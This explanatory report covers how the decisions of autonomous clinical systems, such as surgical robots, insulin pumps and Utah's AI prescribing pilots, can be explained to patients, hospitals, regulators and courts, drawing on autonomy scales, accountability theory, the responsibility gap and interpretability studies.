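# Explaining the decisions of autonomous clinical systems to the people accountable for them

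## Autonomous clinical systems and the decisions they make

An autonomous clinical system is a robot or computer program that selects and carries out a clinical action, or issues a clinical decision, without a person approving each step. Examples include an insulin pump that sets its own dose from a glucose sensor and a program that renews a prescription and sends it to the pharmacy before any doctor has looked at it. When such a system harms a patient, somebody has to be able to explain what it did and why to the patient, the hospital, a regulator and perhaps a court. How hard that is depends largely on what the system was deciding. In much of what is called robotic surgery or medical AI, a person makes all the decisions.

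### Remote control, automation and advice

Most surgical robots are remote-controlled tools. The surgeon sits at a console and uses two hand controllers and a set of pedals to move the instruments inside the patient. Software scales down the surgeon's movements and filters out tremor, but it does not choose where to cut. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of general surgery done with robots rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. Surgeons presumably controlled the robots by hand in almost all of those operations, so the rise is a poor guide to autonomy.

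Autonomy also differs from fixed automation. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a review of how control in robotic surgery is divided between people and machines, defines machine automation as the execution of a defined function by encoded rules, with limited human input in real time. It defines machine autonomy as a system's ability to take in a situation, choose what to do and do it, within a defined field of work and under a declared degree of human oversight. A drip pump that a nurse sets to a constant rate is clearly automation. A device like the cardiac pacemaker is harder to classify, because it also follows encoded rules but senses the heart and chooses at each beat whether to fire. It counts as autonomous under the definition used here because nobody approves each pulse, even though a cardiologist can read the rule from its settings.

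A program that reads a brain scan and suggests a stroke treatment gives advice, and the clinician who reads its output makes the decision. This was the normal arrangement in 2023. *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British report by the National Engineering Policy Centre based on interviews across the sector, found no healthcare system that operated autonomously and made informed decisions in complex environments. The program's output counts as advice because a clinician must approve it. If a hospital drops that requirement, the same program becomes an autonomous clinical system without any change to its code.

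### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph of a retina, into an output, such as a probability of disease. In machine learning, a training procedure rather than a person sets the numbers inside the function, called *parameters*, by adjusting them until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A *neural network* is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds the products, applies another simple function and passes the result to the next layer. Large networks have billions of parameters.

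A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a surgical robot, the situation might be the current camera image and the position of the arms, and the action might be the next few millimetres of movement. A policy can be a single line written by a person ("if glucose falls below this level, stop the insulin") or a neural network. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and with further training it can hold a conversation or take a medical history. An *agent* is a program that works towards a goal over several steps, picking an action, taking in the result and picking again. Many agents are language models with access to tools such as a pharmacy database.

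Developers of medical systems usually lock the parameters before deployment. The National Engineering Policy Centre treated a locked system as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and warned that a system that keeps learning in use may lose that property. The equation of locked with deterministic does not fully hold for language models, which commonly generate text partly at random even when their parameters are locked.

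### Six levels of autonomy

Surgeons and engineers usually rank robots on a scale from 0 to 5 that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. The examples for levels 1 to 3 below follow *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which sorted devices on a version of this scale.

| Level | Division of work | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything | A hand-held grasper for keyhole surgery |
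| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | da Vinci, whose instruments follow the surgeon's hands |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon sets a task and the robot runs a preprogrammed action | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The system draws up a plan for this patient and the surgeon accepts or changes it | iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
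| 4, high autonomy | The system makes decisions during the procedure under a surgeon's supervision | A robot that removes a gallbladder while a surgeon watches (hypothetical) |
| 5, full autonomy | No person takes part | A robot that operates alone (hypothetical) |

Lee and colleagues searched three databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3, the highest level found. The three at level 3 plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair follicle harvesting.

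The three level-3 robots are the most autonomous in the sample but not the newest. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015. Machine learning does not explain their higher level of autonomy. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped with tasks such as steering the camera and taking measurements. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, came with clinical test data.

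One researcher did the screening for the count, which stops in December 2023 and covers only devices that the FDA regards as moderate risk. It therefore leaves out implanted pacemakers and the lasers that reshape the cornea, which need a stricter kind of approval. Marano and colleagues still relied on the count in October 2026.

Readers of the scale disagree about where bone-milling robots belong on it. The TSolution One's planning software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone for the implant by itself while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put active bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, no cleared system has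 any autonomy, which would leave such robots off the scale.

The disagreement arises because the scale combines two things, carrying out a plan and choosing one, and not because anyone has the facts of the machine wrong. Gumbs and colleagues base their rating on the fact that the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, performs the step that alters tissue, though they concede that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". Lee and colleagues place a robot at level 3 when it generates a strategy for the individual patient. An eye laser has a lot of autonomy in carrying out a plan but almost none in choosing one, since the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye before the laser runs the sequence. Prescription software does choose, but its only physical act is to send a message. Gumbs and colleagues go further and place the pacemaker and the implanted defibrillator at level 5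 "in all but name". They argue that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous, and a generous reading of the upper levels suits that argument.

When someone has to account for an injury, whether the machine chose a step matters more than whether it carried the step out. If a laser removes the wrong amount of cornea, an investigator can compare the cut with the settings a surgeon entered and find out whether the machine departed from them or the settings were wrong. If the machine chose the step itself during the procedure, there may be no prior plan to compare it with. The investigator therefore needs to know which choices the machine made, as well as its level on the scale.

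### Where autonomy stands in late 2026

Surgical robots still make very few decisions. Yang and colleagues report that no system has reached level 5 and that robots with AI mostly assist clinicians. They think catheter procedures inside blood vessels are the closest to automation, because a computer can map the route through the vessels from images and the movements amount to pushing, pulling and twisting a wire. Even there, the system they outline would propose a plan for each subtask, wait for a physician's approval and then carry it out under close supervision, which is roughly level 3.

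Experimental robots have done more. Some have stitched intestine together under supervision in controlled conditions, and a research robot called SRT-H has clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of gallbladders taken from pigs. Marano and colleagues caution that such results do not show that a robot can manage an operation or a patient autonomously. The humanoid robots that operated in July 2026 are not evidence of this either, because people controlled them remotely.

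Autonomous diagnosis came earlier, in 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues its result without a clinician reading the images. The program looks only for this disease and tells the clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) lists AI for retinal imaging among the 21 billing codes that would move into it.

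Closed-loop insulin delivery is probably the autonomous clinical system that most people with a chronic illness would recognise. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Most of these systems are hybrids, in which the user still has to enter meals, but nobody approves the individual doses between meals or overnight.

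Prescribing is the newest use of autonomous clinical systems, and Utah offers a useful example. The state runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which it sets aside certain rules so that a company can test a product. The first prescribing company in the sandbox was Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers questions and pays $4. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and, if it finds no problem, can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor.

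In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, described Doctronic's pilot as renewal without physician involvement, but this applies only to the pilot's final stage. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The program then works alone. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, and the state declined. Doctors were still reviewing every refill in July, although the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It is unclear whether it has done so since.

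The early results are decent, but Doctronic's own physicians supplied most of them. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that over the first five months the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That 91% is hard to judge without knowing how often doctors agree among themselves, but slides from the State of Utah suggest that reviewers agreed with the program about as often as with one another, and that its errors tended to be cautious. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The volume is also small, as the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of data that the Utah public broadcaster KUER published.

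On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term medicines, and Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders. The third company, Nolla Health, has an app that starts new treatment rather than renewing existing prescriptions. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to pick one of eight creams or gels.

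For the first 100 patients of Nolla's acne-prescribing app, physicians review each prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions without prior review and a physician checks them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month, as HealthDay reported in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). To move up a stage, the app must match the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no case that called for an immediate stop or referral, according to Holland & Knight. The app therefore gives advice in the first stage and becomes an autonomous clinical system in the second, even if the software stays the same. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, including those no clinician reviewed before they reached the pharmacist.

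### An invented case

None of the robots in the FDA count makes its own decisions through a whole operation, so the following case, which illustrates the harder questions about explanation, is invented.

A level-4 robot is removing a patient's gallbladder while a surgeon supervises. The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The robot has to clip and cut the cystic duct and leave the common bile duct intact. The two ducts lie close together and can look alike, especially in inflamed tissue.

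The robot works from a camera image. One neural network labels the structures in view, and a second, the policy, picks the next action. In this operation the first network mislabels the common bile duct as the cystic duct. The label stays on the surgeon's monitor for several seconds. The surgeon is watching and has a stop button, but does not press it, and the robot clips the common bile duct. Bile can no longer drain from the liver. Two days later the patient's skin and eyes turn yellow, and a scan shows the clip on the wrong duct.

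## Who must answer for a machine's decision, and what an explanation must give them

When a scan shows that a surgical robot has clipped the common bile duct, the patient will want to know what went wrong and will probably ask the surgeon. But the robot chose the duct, and questioning or disciplining it would achieve little. The surgeon who watched, the hospital that bought the robot or the company that built it could answer instead, but each knows only part of what happened.

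### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever can demand the account, such as a court, an employer or an audit office, and it need not have hired the actor. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition, which is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as general praise for well-run institutions.

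Bovens included consequences because an actor who faces none is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and the forum need not impose them. An ombudsman can expose a failing and leave the penalty to others. Bovens also separated accountability from transparency. If the robot's manufacturer publishes its accuracy figures, anyone can read them, but that doesn't entitle any reader to ask a follow-up question and insist on a reply. A hospital committee that can question the surgeon, judge the answers and restrict the surgeon's operating rights meets the whole definition.

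The definition does not include a standard for the forum to judge the conduct against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, makes the standard an explicit part of the relationship. A hospital would need one because a committee could compare the robot with an average surgeon, the best surgeon in the building or the manufacturer's specification, and each comparison might lead to a different verdict on the same clip.

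Who belongs to the forum is also an open question. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), people harmed by blameworthy action are almost always entitled to demand explanations. That rule is hard to apply to the patient with the blocked duct, who cannot tell whether anyone acted badly until somebody explains what happened. It seems better to include the patient in the forum on the basis of the injury alone.

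The robot itself is poorly suited to the role of actor. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a similar definition to AI and finds that too often people cannot question a system, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. Questioning has become easier, since a chatbot can reply when a patient asks why it refused a prescription, though the reply may be false. Sanctions are still the obstacle, because if a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model, the company bears the loss. People and organisations therefore have to account for autonomous clinical systems.

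### Cause, liability and culpability

*Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, 2019) divides responsibility for autonomous surgery into accountability, liability and culpability. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for damage. It can fall on the manufacturer of a defective robot, an operator who misuses it or whoever maintained it badly, but under the law the paper describes, it cannot fall on the robot. Culpability is fault that warrants punishment. It requires that someone freely chose the harmful act or took no trouble to avoid it, so only people can be culpable.

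O'Sullivan and colleagues use "accountability" differently from Bovens. They mean a system's capacity to explain its actions, which they say is in one sense simple to achieve, because the robot only has to supply a record of its inputs, internal state and outputs. They admit that such a record may not be enough to make sense of a very complex system. Another problem is that their definition would count a robot with a good recorder as accountable even if its manufacturer refused to speak to the patient. This capacity is worth having, but it is closer to traceability.

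Causing a harm is different from being responsible for it. In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) imagine an owner who leaves a cleaning robot in a room with a vase and returns an hour later to find it broken. The robot is the obvious suspect, but a cat may have come in through the window, or a small earthquake may have shaken the room. Even if the robot broke the vase, the responsibility might lie with an owner who ignored the instructions or a manufacturer who gave the robot no means of detecting vases. Liability is a further question for lawyers. Kacianka and colleagues accept that "We do not know" is sometimes the best answer.

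The clipped duct has several causes. The robot would have left the duct alone without the false label, or if the surgeon had pressed the stop button. Neither fact settles who was at fault. The surgeon would be culpable if they had been reading messages on a phone instead of watching, and the manufacturer would be culpable if it had sold the robot without a warning, knowing that the network confused ducts in inflamed tissue. Some legal systems could make the manufacturer pay for a defect even if nobody was careless. A surgeon who did everything right would still owe the patient an account of what happened.

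People may resist giving such an account because it feels like a confession. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates being answerable from being blameworthy. A person first owes an answer, and can be blamed only if that answer fails. The answer can be a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, or an excuse, which admits the fault but gives a reason not to blame the person for it. The surgeon might justify doing nothing by pointing out that the label fitted what the camera showed, or might offer the excuse that they should have stopped the robot but an anaesthetic alarm had just gone off. The justification, at least, depends on facts about the robot that the surgeon may not have.

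### The clinician on both sides

The supervising surgeon must answer to the patient, and the manufacturer ought to answer to the surgeon. To tell the patient why the robot clipped the wrong duct, the surgeon has to find out what the network received from the camera, how often it mistakes one duct for the other, and how reliable the label on the monitor was. Only the manufacturer is likely to know these things.

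*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a doctor who uses a diagnostic program and cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The doctor cannot see how the program separates positive cases from negative ones, and to an important extent neither can its designers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in *moral accountability*, meaning the everyday ability to explain one's conduct to others. Some of the obstacles are commercial. Companies withhold details of their products to frustrate competitors and keep customers dependent on their support, even when their own engineers understand the mechanism.

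*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives an example from outside medicine. When an algorithm turns down an employee for promotion, the employee may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department, but the software's developer does not owe them one. The paper concludes that when a system's user must answer for its decisions and its developer need not, people get answerability formally but not substantially. A surgeon in that position could explain little beyond what is in the manufacturer's brochure.

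By Bovens's definition, the surgeon can hold the manufacturer to account only if the manufacturer has to reply and could face consequences. One surgeon can stop using the robot, but that puts little pressure on the manufacturer. A hospital has more power because it can use the purchase contract to require the manufacturer to disclose data after an injury. Statutes impose some duties as well. The best time to negotiate such a clause is before the purchase, while the manufacturer still wants the sale.

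*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* holds that surgeons remain responsible when an AI system recommends an inappropriate operation, and that they may increasingly have to justify departing from its advice as well. The National Engineering Policy Centre similarly says that a clinician who does not act on a system's recommendation may look culpable if the patient then does badly, and that fear of litigation could push clinicians towards trusting the machine. Both sources describe systems that give advice, but the surgeon in the bile duct case received no recommendation and had only a few seconds to object. The clinician named on one of Nolla's acne prescriptions may not have had even a few seconds to do so.

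### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines nobody can fairly answer. The argument runs as follows.

1. A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has both control and knowledge over a machine that learns.
3. So nobody can fairly answer for what such a machine does.

Matthias starts with ordinary devices. An operating manual describes what a device will do and so passes control from the maker to the user. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode. To show how a learning machine upsets this arrangement, Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for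 half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it left the factory. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, so he expected the gap in responsibility to widen.

The requirement of control and knowledge is plausible for blame but much less so for the duty to explain. A hospital director, for example, can owe an inquest an account of a death that the director neither controlled nor knew about. Matthias mentions two senses of responsibility, being able to offer an explanation and being a proper target of resentment or praise, but applies the same requirement to both. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore read his argument as being about culpability alone, which they treat as one of four responsibility gaps. The other three concern explaining oneself to other people, explaining public decisions to the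 public, and recognising and meeting one's obligations before anything goes wrong.

One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible when the system wrongly tells a healthy person that they have cancer. That may be right about blame, but the designers chose that balance for a reason, and they could explain the reason to the person who got the false alarm.

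Even for blame, the requirement has qualifications. *Artificial intelligence in health care* states that lack of control excuses a person only if recklessness did not cause it, and that ignorance excuses a person only if it was not negligent. For example, a hospital that never asked how often the robot confuses ducts cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

The claim that nobody has control and knowledge over a learning machine is strongest for machines that go on learning in use, like the lift. Locking a clinical system before release prevents such changes, but its individual outputs remain unpredictable, since nobody could have worked out from the network's parameters that it would mislabel this patient's duct. O'Sullivan and colleagues still think the unpredictability is exaggerated, because a machine learns within a framework that its designers set. They cite AlphaGo, the program that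 beat leading players of the board game Go. Some of its moves astonished experts, but it was entirely predictable that it would play moves that helped it win. Similarly, the manufacturer cannot know which duct the robot will mislabel, but it can find out roughly how often the robot mislabels ducts and in what kind of tissue. With that knowledge, the manufacturer can probably answer for letting the robot operate on badly inflamed gallbladders, but not for this particular clip.

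The surgeon's control is also a matter of degree. A stop button gives real control only to someone who can see within a few seconds that the label is wrong.

These points lead to the most common reply to Matthias, that people are responsible for choosing to deploy the machine and for how they supervise it. He partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he calls that a different point. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists such duties for institutions, which must select, configure, resource and supervise the systems they use. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* accepts that opaque systems create responsibility gaps and proposes that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies address them by taking on shared responsibility.

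This reply fails when everyone has chosen well. Suppose the robot injures fewer ducts than surgeons do, the hospital checked this before buying it, and the surgeon watched closely. Then no one is to blame for the injury. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept such cases and compare them to a bridge that collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, because it is still unclear whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. The problem gets worse as more people are involved. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, expect surgeons, support staff and manufacturers to share more of the work as robots become more autonomous, which will blur who is responsible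 for what. Each of them may then have a decent excuse, as people in large bureaucracies did long before machine learning.

In some cases, therefore, nobody can fairly be blamed, and a society can probably live with that, as it does with accidents generally. Matthias's argument does not show that nobody can be responsible for explaining these cases. Whoever put the robot into the operating theatre can take on the duty to find out what happened and tell the patient, even when they find that nobody was at fault.

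### Whom the public blames

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports the iRobotSurgeon survey, which ran throughout 2020 and collected 2,191 completed questionnaires from 78 countries. Respondents read five hypothetical cases in which a patient was harmed and chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible.

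| Scenario | What happens | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surgeon operating by remote control cuts a major blood vessel | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| 2 | A robotic telescope misinforms the surgeon about where a vessel lies | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| 3 | A robot misplaces a spinal screw although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| 4 | A robot replaces a hip as planned while a surgeon supervises, and the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
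| 5 | A robot using a technique it developed itself cannot manage a complication in cancer surgery | Manufacturer, 36.7% |

Respondents largely agreed on who was responsible when a surgeon made the decisions or a device had plainly malfunctioned, but they split once the robot decided how to operate. In scenario 5, the robot made every decision, including whether the patient needed surgery, but 33.4% of respondents still held the surgeon most responsible and another 23.3% chose the hospital. The paper takes this as support for researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

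However, the surgeon in scenario 5 had referred the patient to the robot, and some respondents may have been blaming the referral. The surgeon in scenario 4 had recommended the hip replacement. In both cases, respondents could have been judging the choice to use the machine, as the reply to Matthias recommends. The survey results cannot distinguish this from scapegoating because the survey recorded only who was most responsible, not what for. The sample was also unrepresentative, since respondents were recruited through the collaborators' social networks and an online service that paid a dollar per response.

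The stories did not explain why the robot acted as it did in scenarios 4 and 5, and an explanation could have changed the answers. The paper cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed the humans involved less when an autonomous robot's decisions were more transparent. Surgeons therefore have a selfish reason to want good explanations, in addition to their duty to patients.

### Five words that are easy to confuse

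Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that writers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms. In the case of the clipped duct, each would leave different questions unanswered.

*Transparency* is openness about how a system works and how its makers built and tested it. The manufacturer might publish the network's training data, test results and code. The patient could then learn that the network labels nearly all ducts correctly without learning why it mislabelled this one.

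A model is *interpretable* if a person can read and follow its working without a separate tool to explain it. If a short list of rules about the width and position of a duct had produced the label, an investigator could check them and find the one that caused the error. The investigator could not tell from the rules whether the camera image was accurate, or whether it was sensible to let a robot operate by them.

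*Traceability* is the ability to follow a decision back through recorded steps to its inputs. A good record would show the camera image, the label, the policy's command and the time of each. It would show that the error occurred in the labelling network and not in the robot's arm, but it would not show why the network chose that label. The National Engineering Policy Centre warns that without traceability it can be difficult to assign accountability when a patient is harmed.

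An *explanation* answers a particular person's question about why the system did one thing and not another. For example, a network might have mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct because it relied heavily on position, and inflammation had pulled the common bile duct to where the cystic duct usually lies. That explanation would satisfy an engineer, but the patient could reasonably go on to ask why anyone had allowed a network with that weakness to be used on an inflamed gallbladder.

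A *justification* answers that second question by giving reasons the conduct was acceptable. The hospital might show that the robot injures fewer ducts than its surgeons do. That justification can hold even if nobody discovers why this label was wrong. But even a complete explanation of the error can leave the manufacturer without a justification, for instance if the company knew about the weakness.

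Amann and colleagues also distinguish understanding how a system reaches its conclusions in general from understanding one particular output. Doctors use blood tests even though they know only the chemistry behind them and cannot explain any individual result. Some writers conclude that medicine doesn't need explanations of individual decisions if a system is reliable enough. But unlike a blood test, an autonomous system can also act on its result, for example by placing a surgical clip.

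### Why this duct and not that one

The question "Why did the robot clip the common bile duct?" has too many true answers. The motor closed the jaws of the clip applier, the policy issued a command, the network supplied a false label, and the patient had a diseased gallbladder. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research by philosophers and psychologists on everyday explanation, and one of its main findings is that why-questions are *contrastive*. People want to know why one thing, which philosophers call the *fact*, happened rather than another, the *foil*, even when they mention only the fact. A good answer identifies what caused the difference between the two and can leave out everything they have in common.

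An explanation depends heavily on its foil, the alternative with which the decision is compared. In an invented example, the network scores the duct 0.72 for "cystic duct" and 0.25 for "common bile duct", and the manufacturer has programmed the robot to stop and call the surgeon whenever the top score falls below 0.70.

To explain why the robot clipped this duct and not the one beside it, someone would have to identify the features of the image that raised one score above the other, which may be very hard. It is easy to explain why the robot clipped the duct instead of stopping to ask, because its score of 0.72 was above the threshold of 0.70. Somebody at the company chose that threshold, and a forum can ask that person to justify it. The surgeon may have let the robot carry on because the monitor displayed the label without the score. The patient may also want to know why a robot did the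 operation and not a surgeon. Only the hospital can answer that, and it can do so without examining how the network works.

If a patient asks "why" and an engineer starts by analysing the image, the engineer may spend months on the hardest of these questions when the patient meant another, so it is worth first finding out the foil, the alternative the patient is comparing the decision with.

### Four tests of an explanation

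An explanation of a clinical decision has to be faithful, meaning it must state what actually produced the decision. This is hard to judge from the explanation alone. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there, but not at other hospitals. It had learned to recognise traces of the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. An explanation that pointed to shadows on the lungs would have been false, but it would still have persuaded many doctors.

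The audience must also be able to understand the explanation. A printout of every parameter in the labelling network would be perfectly faithful but useless. Amann and colleagues note that developers can work with more complex methods and displays than clinicians or patients can. Simplifying an explanation for a patient nearly always makes it less faithful, and whoever simplifies it should leave out detail without replacing the actual cause with a more comforting one.

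An explanation must be sufficient for the question being asked. For a patient deciding whether to consent, Amann and colleagues suggest that physicians should at least be able to say what the system takes in, what it puts out and how it learned from examples. Those three facts would be badly inadequate for a patient who has just developed jaundice and is asking why.

Finally, an explanation has to arrive in time for someone to act on it. The surgeon had a few seconds before the clip closed. A warning a minute later that the two scores had been closer than usual would have been too late to prevent the mistake, but it might have prompted the surgeon to look again and remove the clip during the same operation, sparing the patient two days with a blocked duct. A complete and faithful analysis six months later could help only future patients.

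### Who asks what

The table applies the tests to the bile duct case. The timings are rough.

| Audience | Main question | When | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising surgeon | Is that the right duct, or should I stop the robot? | In the seconds before the clip | The label, how close the alternative came, and a warning if the tissue looks unusual |
| Patient | Why did this happen to me, and could someone have prevented it? | As soon as doctors find the injury | A truthful account in plain words from someone the patient can question |
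| Hospital review | Did our staff use the robot properly, and should we go on using it? | Days to weeks | The recording, the surgeon's account and the hospital's own complication rates |
| Manufacturer | Which component failed, and will it fail again? | Before the next similar operation | The camera images, the scores and the exact software version |
| Regulator | Is the robot still safe enough to sell? | Before clearance, and again after reports of harm | Error rates by type of patient and reports from other hospitals |
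| Investigator | What sequence of events led to the injury? | Weeks to months | Time-matched records of the robot and the people in the room |
| Court | Did anyone breach a duty, and did that cause the injury? | Months to years | Evidence that experts on both sides can examine and dispute |

These audiences can do different things with an explanation. The surgeon needs information to act on and is not yet judging anyone. The manufacturer wants to fix a fault. The patient, the review committee and the court are forums in Bovens's sense or can prompt one to act, and it matters to them who gives the account as well as whether it is correct.

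Most of the answers in the table depend on data that the manufacturer's software generates and its engineers are best able to read, but the patient may sue the manufacturer and the regulator may penalise it. If the hospital simply forwards the patient's question to the company, it is relying on a possible defendant to explain the injury.

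## Why explanation gets harder as systems grow more complex

The manufacturer of the gallbladder robot could give the hospital the camera images, the code and every parameter of both networks, and its engineers could answer every question honestly. They might still be unable to explain how the robot tells one duct from another, because the true answer may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

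A general argument that explanation gets harder as systems become more complex is based on compression. Compressing a description means shortening it without losing any information, as a computer does when it zips a file.

1. People can follow an explanation only up to a certain length and intricacy.
2. An explanation that is faithful to everything a system does must carry as much information as the system's behaviour contains.
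3. The behaviour of more complex systems compresses less, so it contains more information.
4. So past some level of complexity, an explanation of everything a system does is either too long to follow or partly false.

All three premises are roughly true, but the conclusion is narrower than it looks because it concerns everything a system does, while the patient with the blocked duct is asking about one clip.

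### How much a person can follow

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. An item can be large if the person already knows it, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from this idea and measures which features of an explanation slow people down.

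Lage and colleagues invented aliens with unusual diets or illnesses, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and wrote explanations as short lists of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to predict what a program would recommend, to check a recommendation, or to say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions.

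Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer, and each newly defined concept added about six. People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in place than when the explanation named and defined it separately. None of this had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder explanations. The longest list had only ten lines, and people who struggled most with the practice questions were excluded, so the experiments don't show how complex an explanation can get before accuracy falls. But a surgeon with only a few seconds to stop a robot can't take six more to understand an unfamiliar concept.

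Participants were more accurate at predicting a recommendation than at judging whether a changed fact would change the outcome. This is unfortunate because a patient who asks why the robot clipped one duct rather than another is asking a similar question.

People can also struggle with a model that looks very simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all of them with a model's help. The model was linear, meaning it multiplied each input by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants got a version with two inputs and others a version with eight. Half of each group could see the numbers inside the model, and the other half saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments,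 so any difference in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the workings of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, while those who could see the workings of the eight-input model were the worst, worse even than people who saw no workings. The model also badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who could see its workings stayed closer to that mistaken price than those who could not.

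A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had similar results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model's workings had overloaded people and kept them from noticing the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

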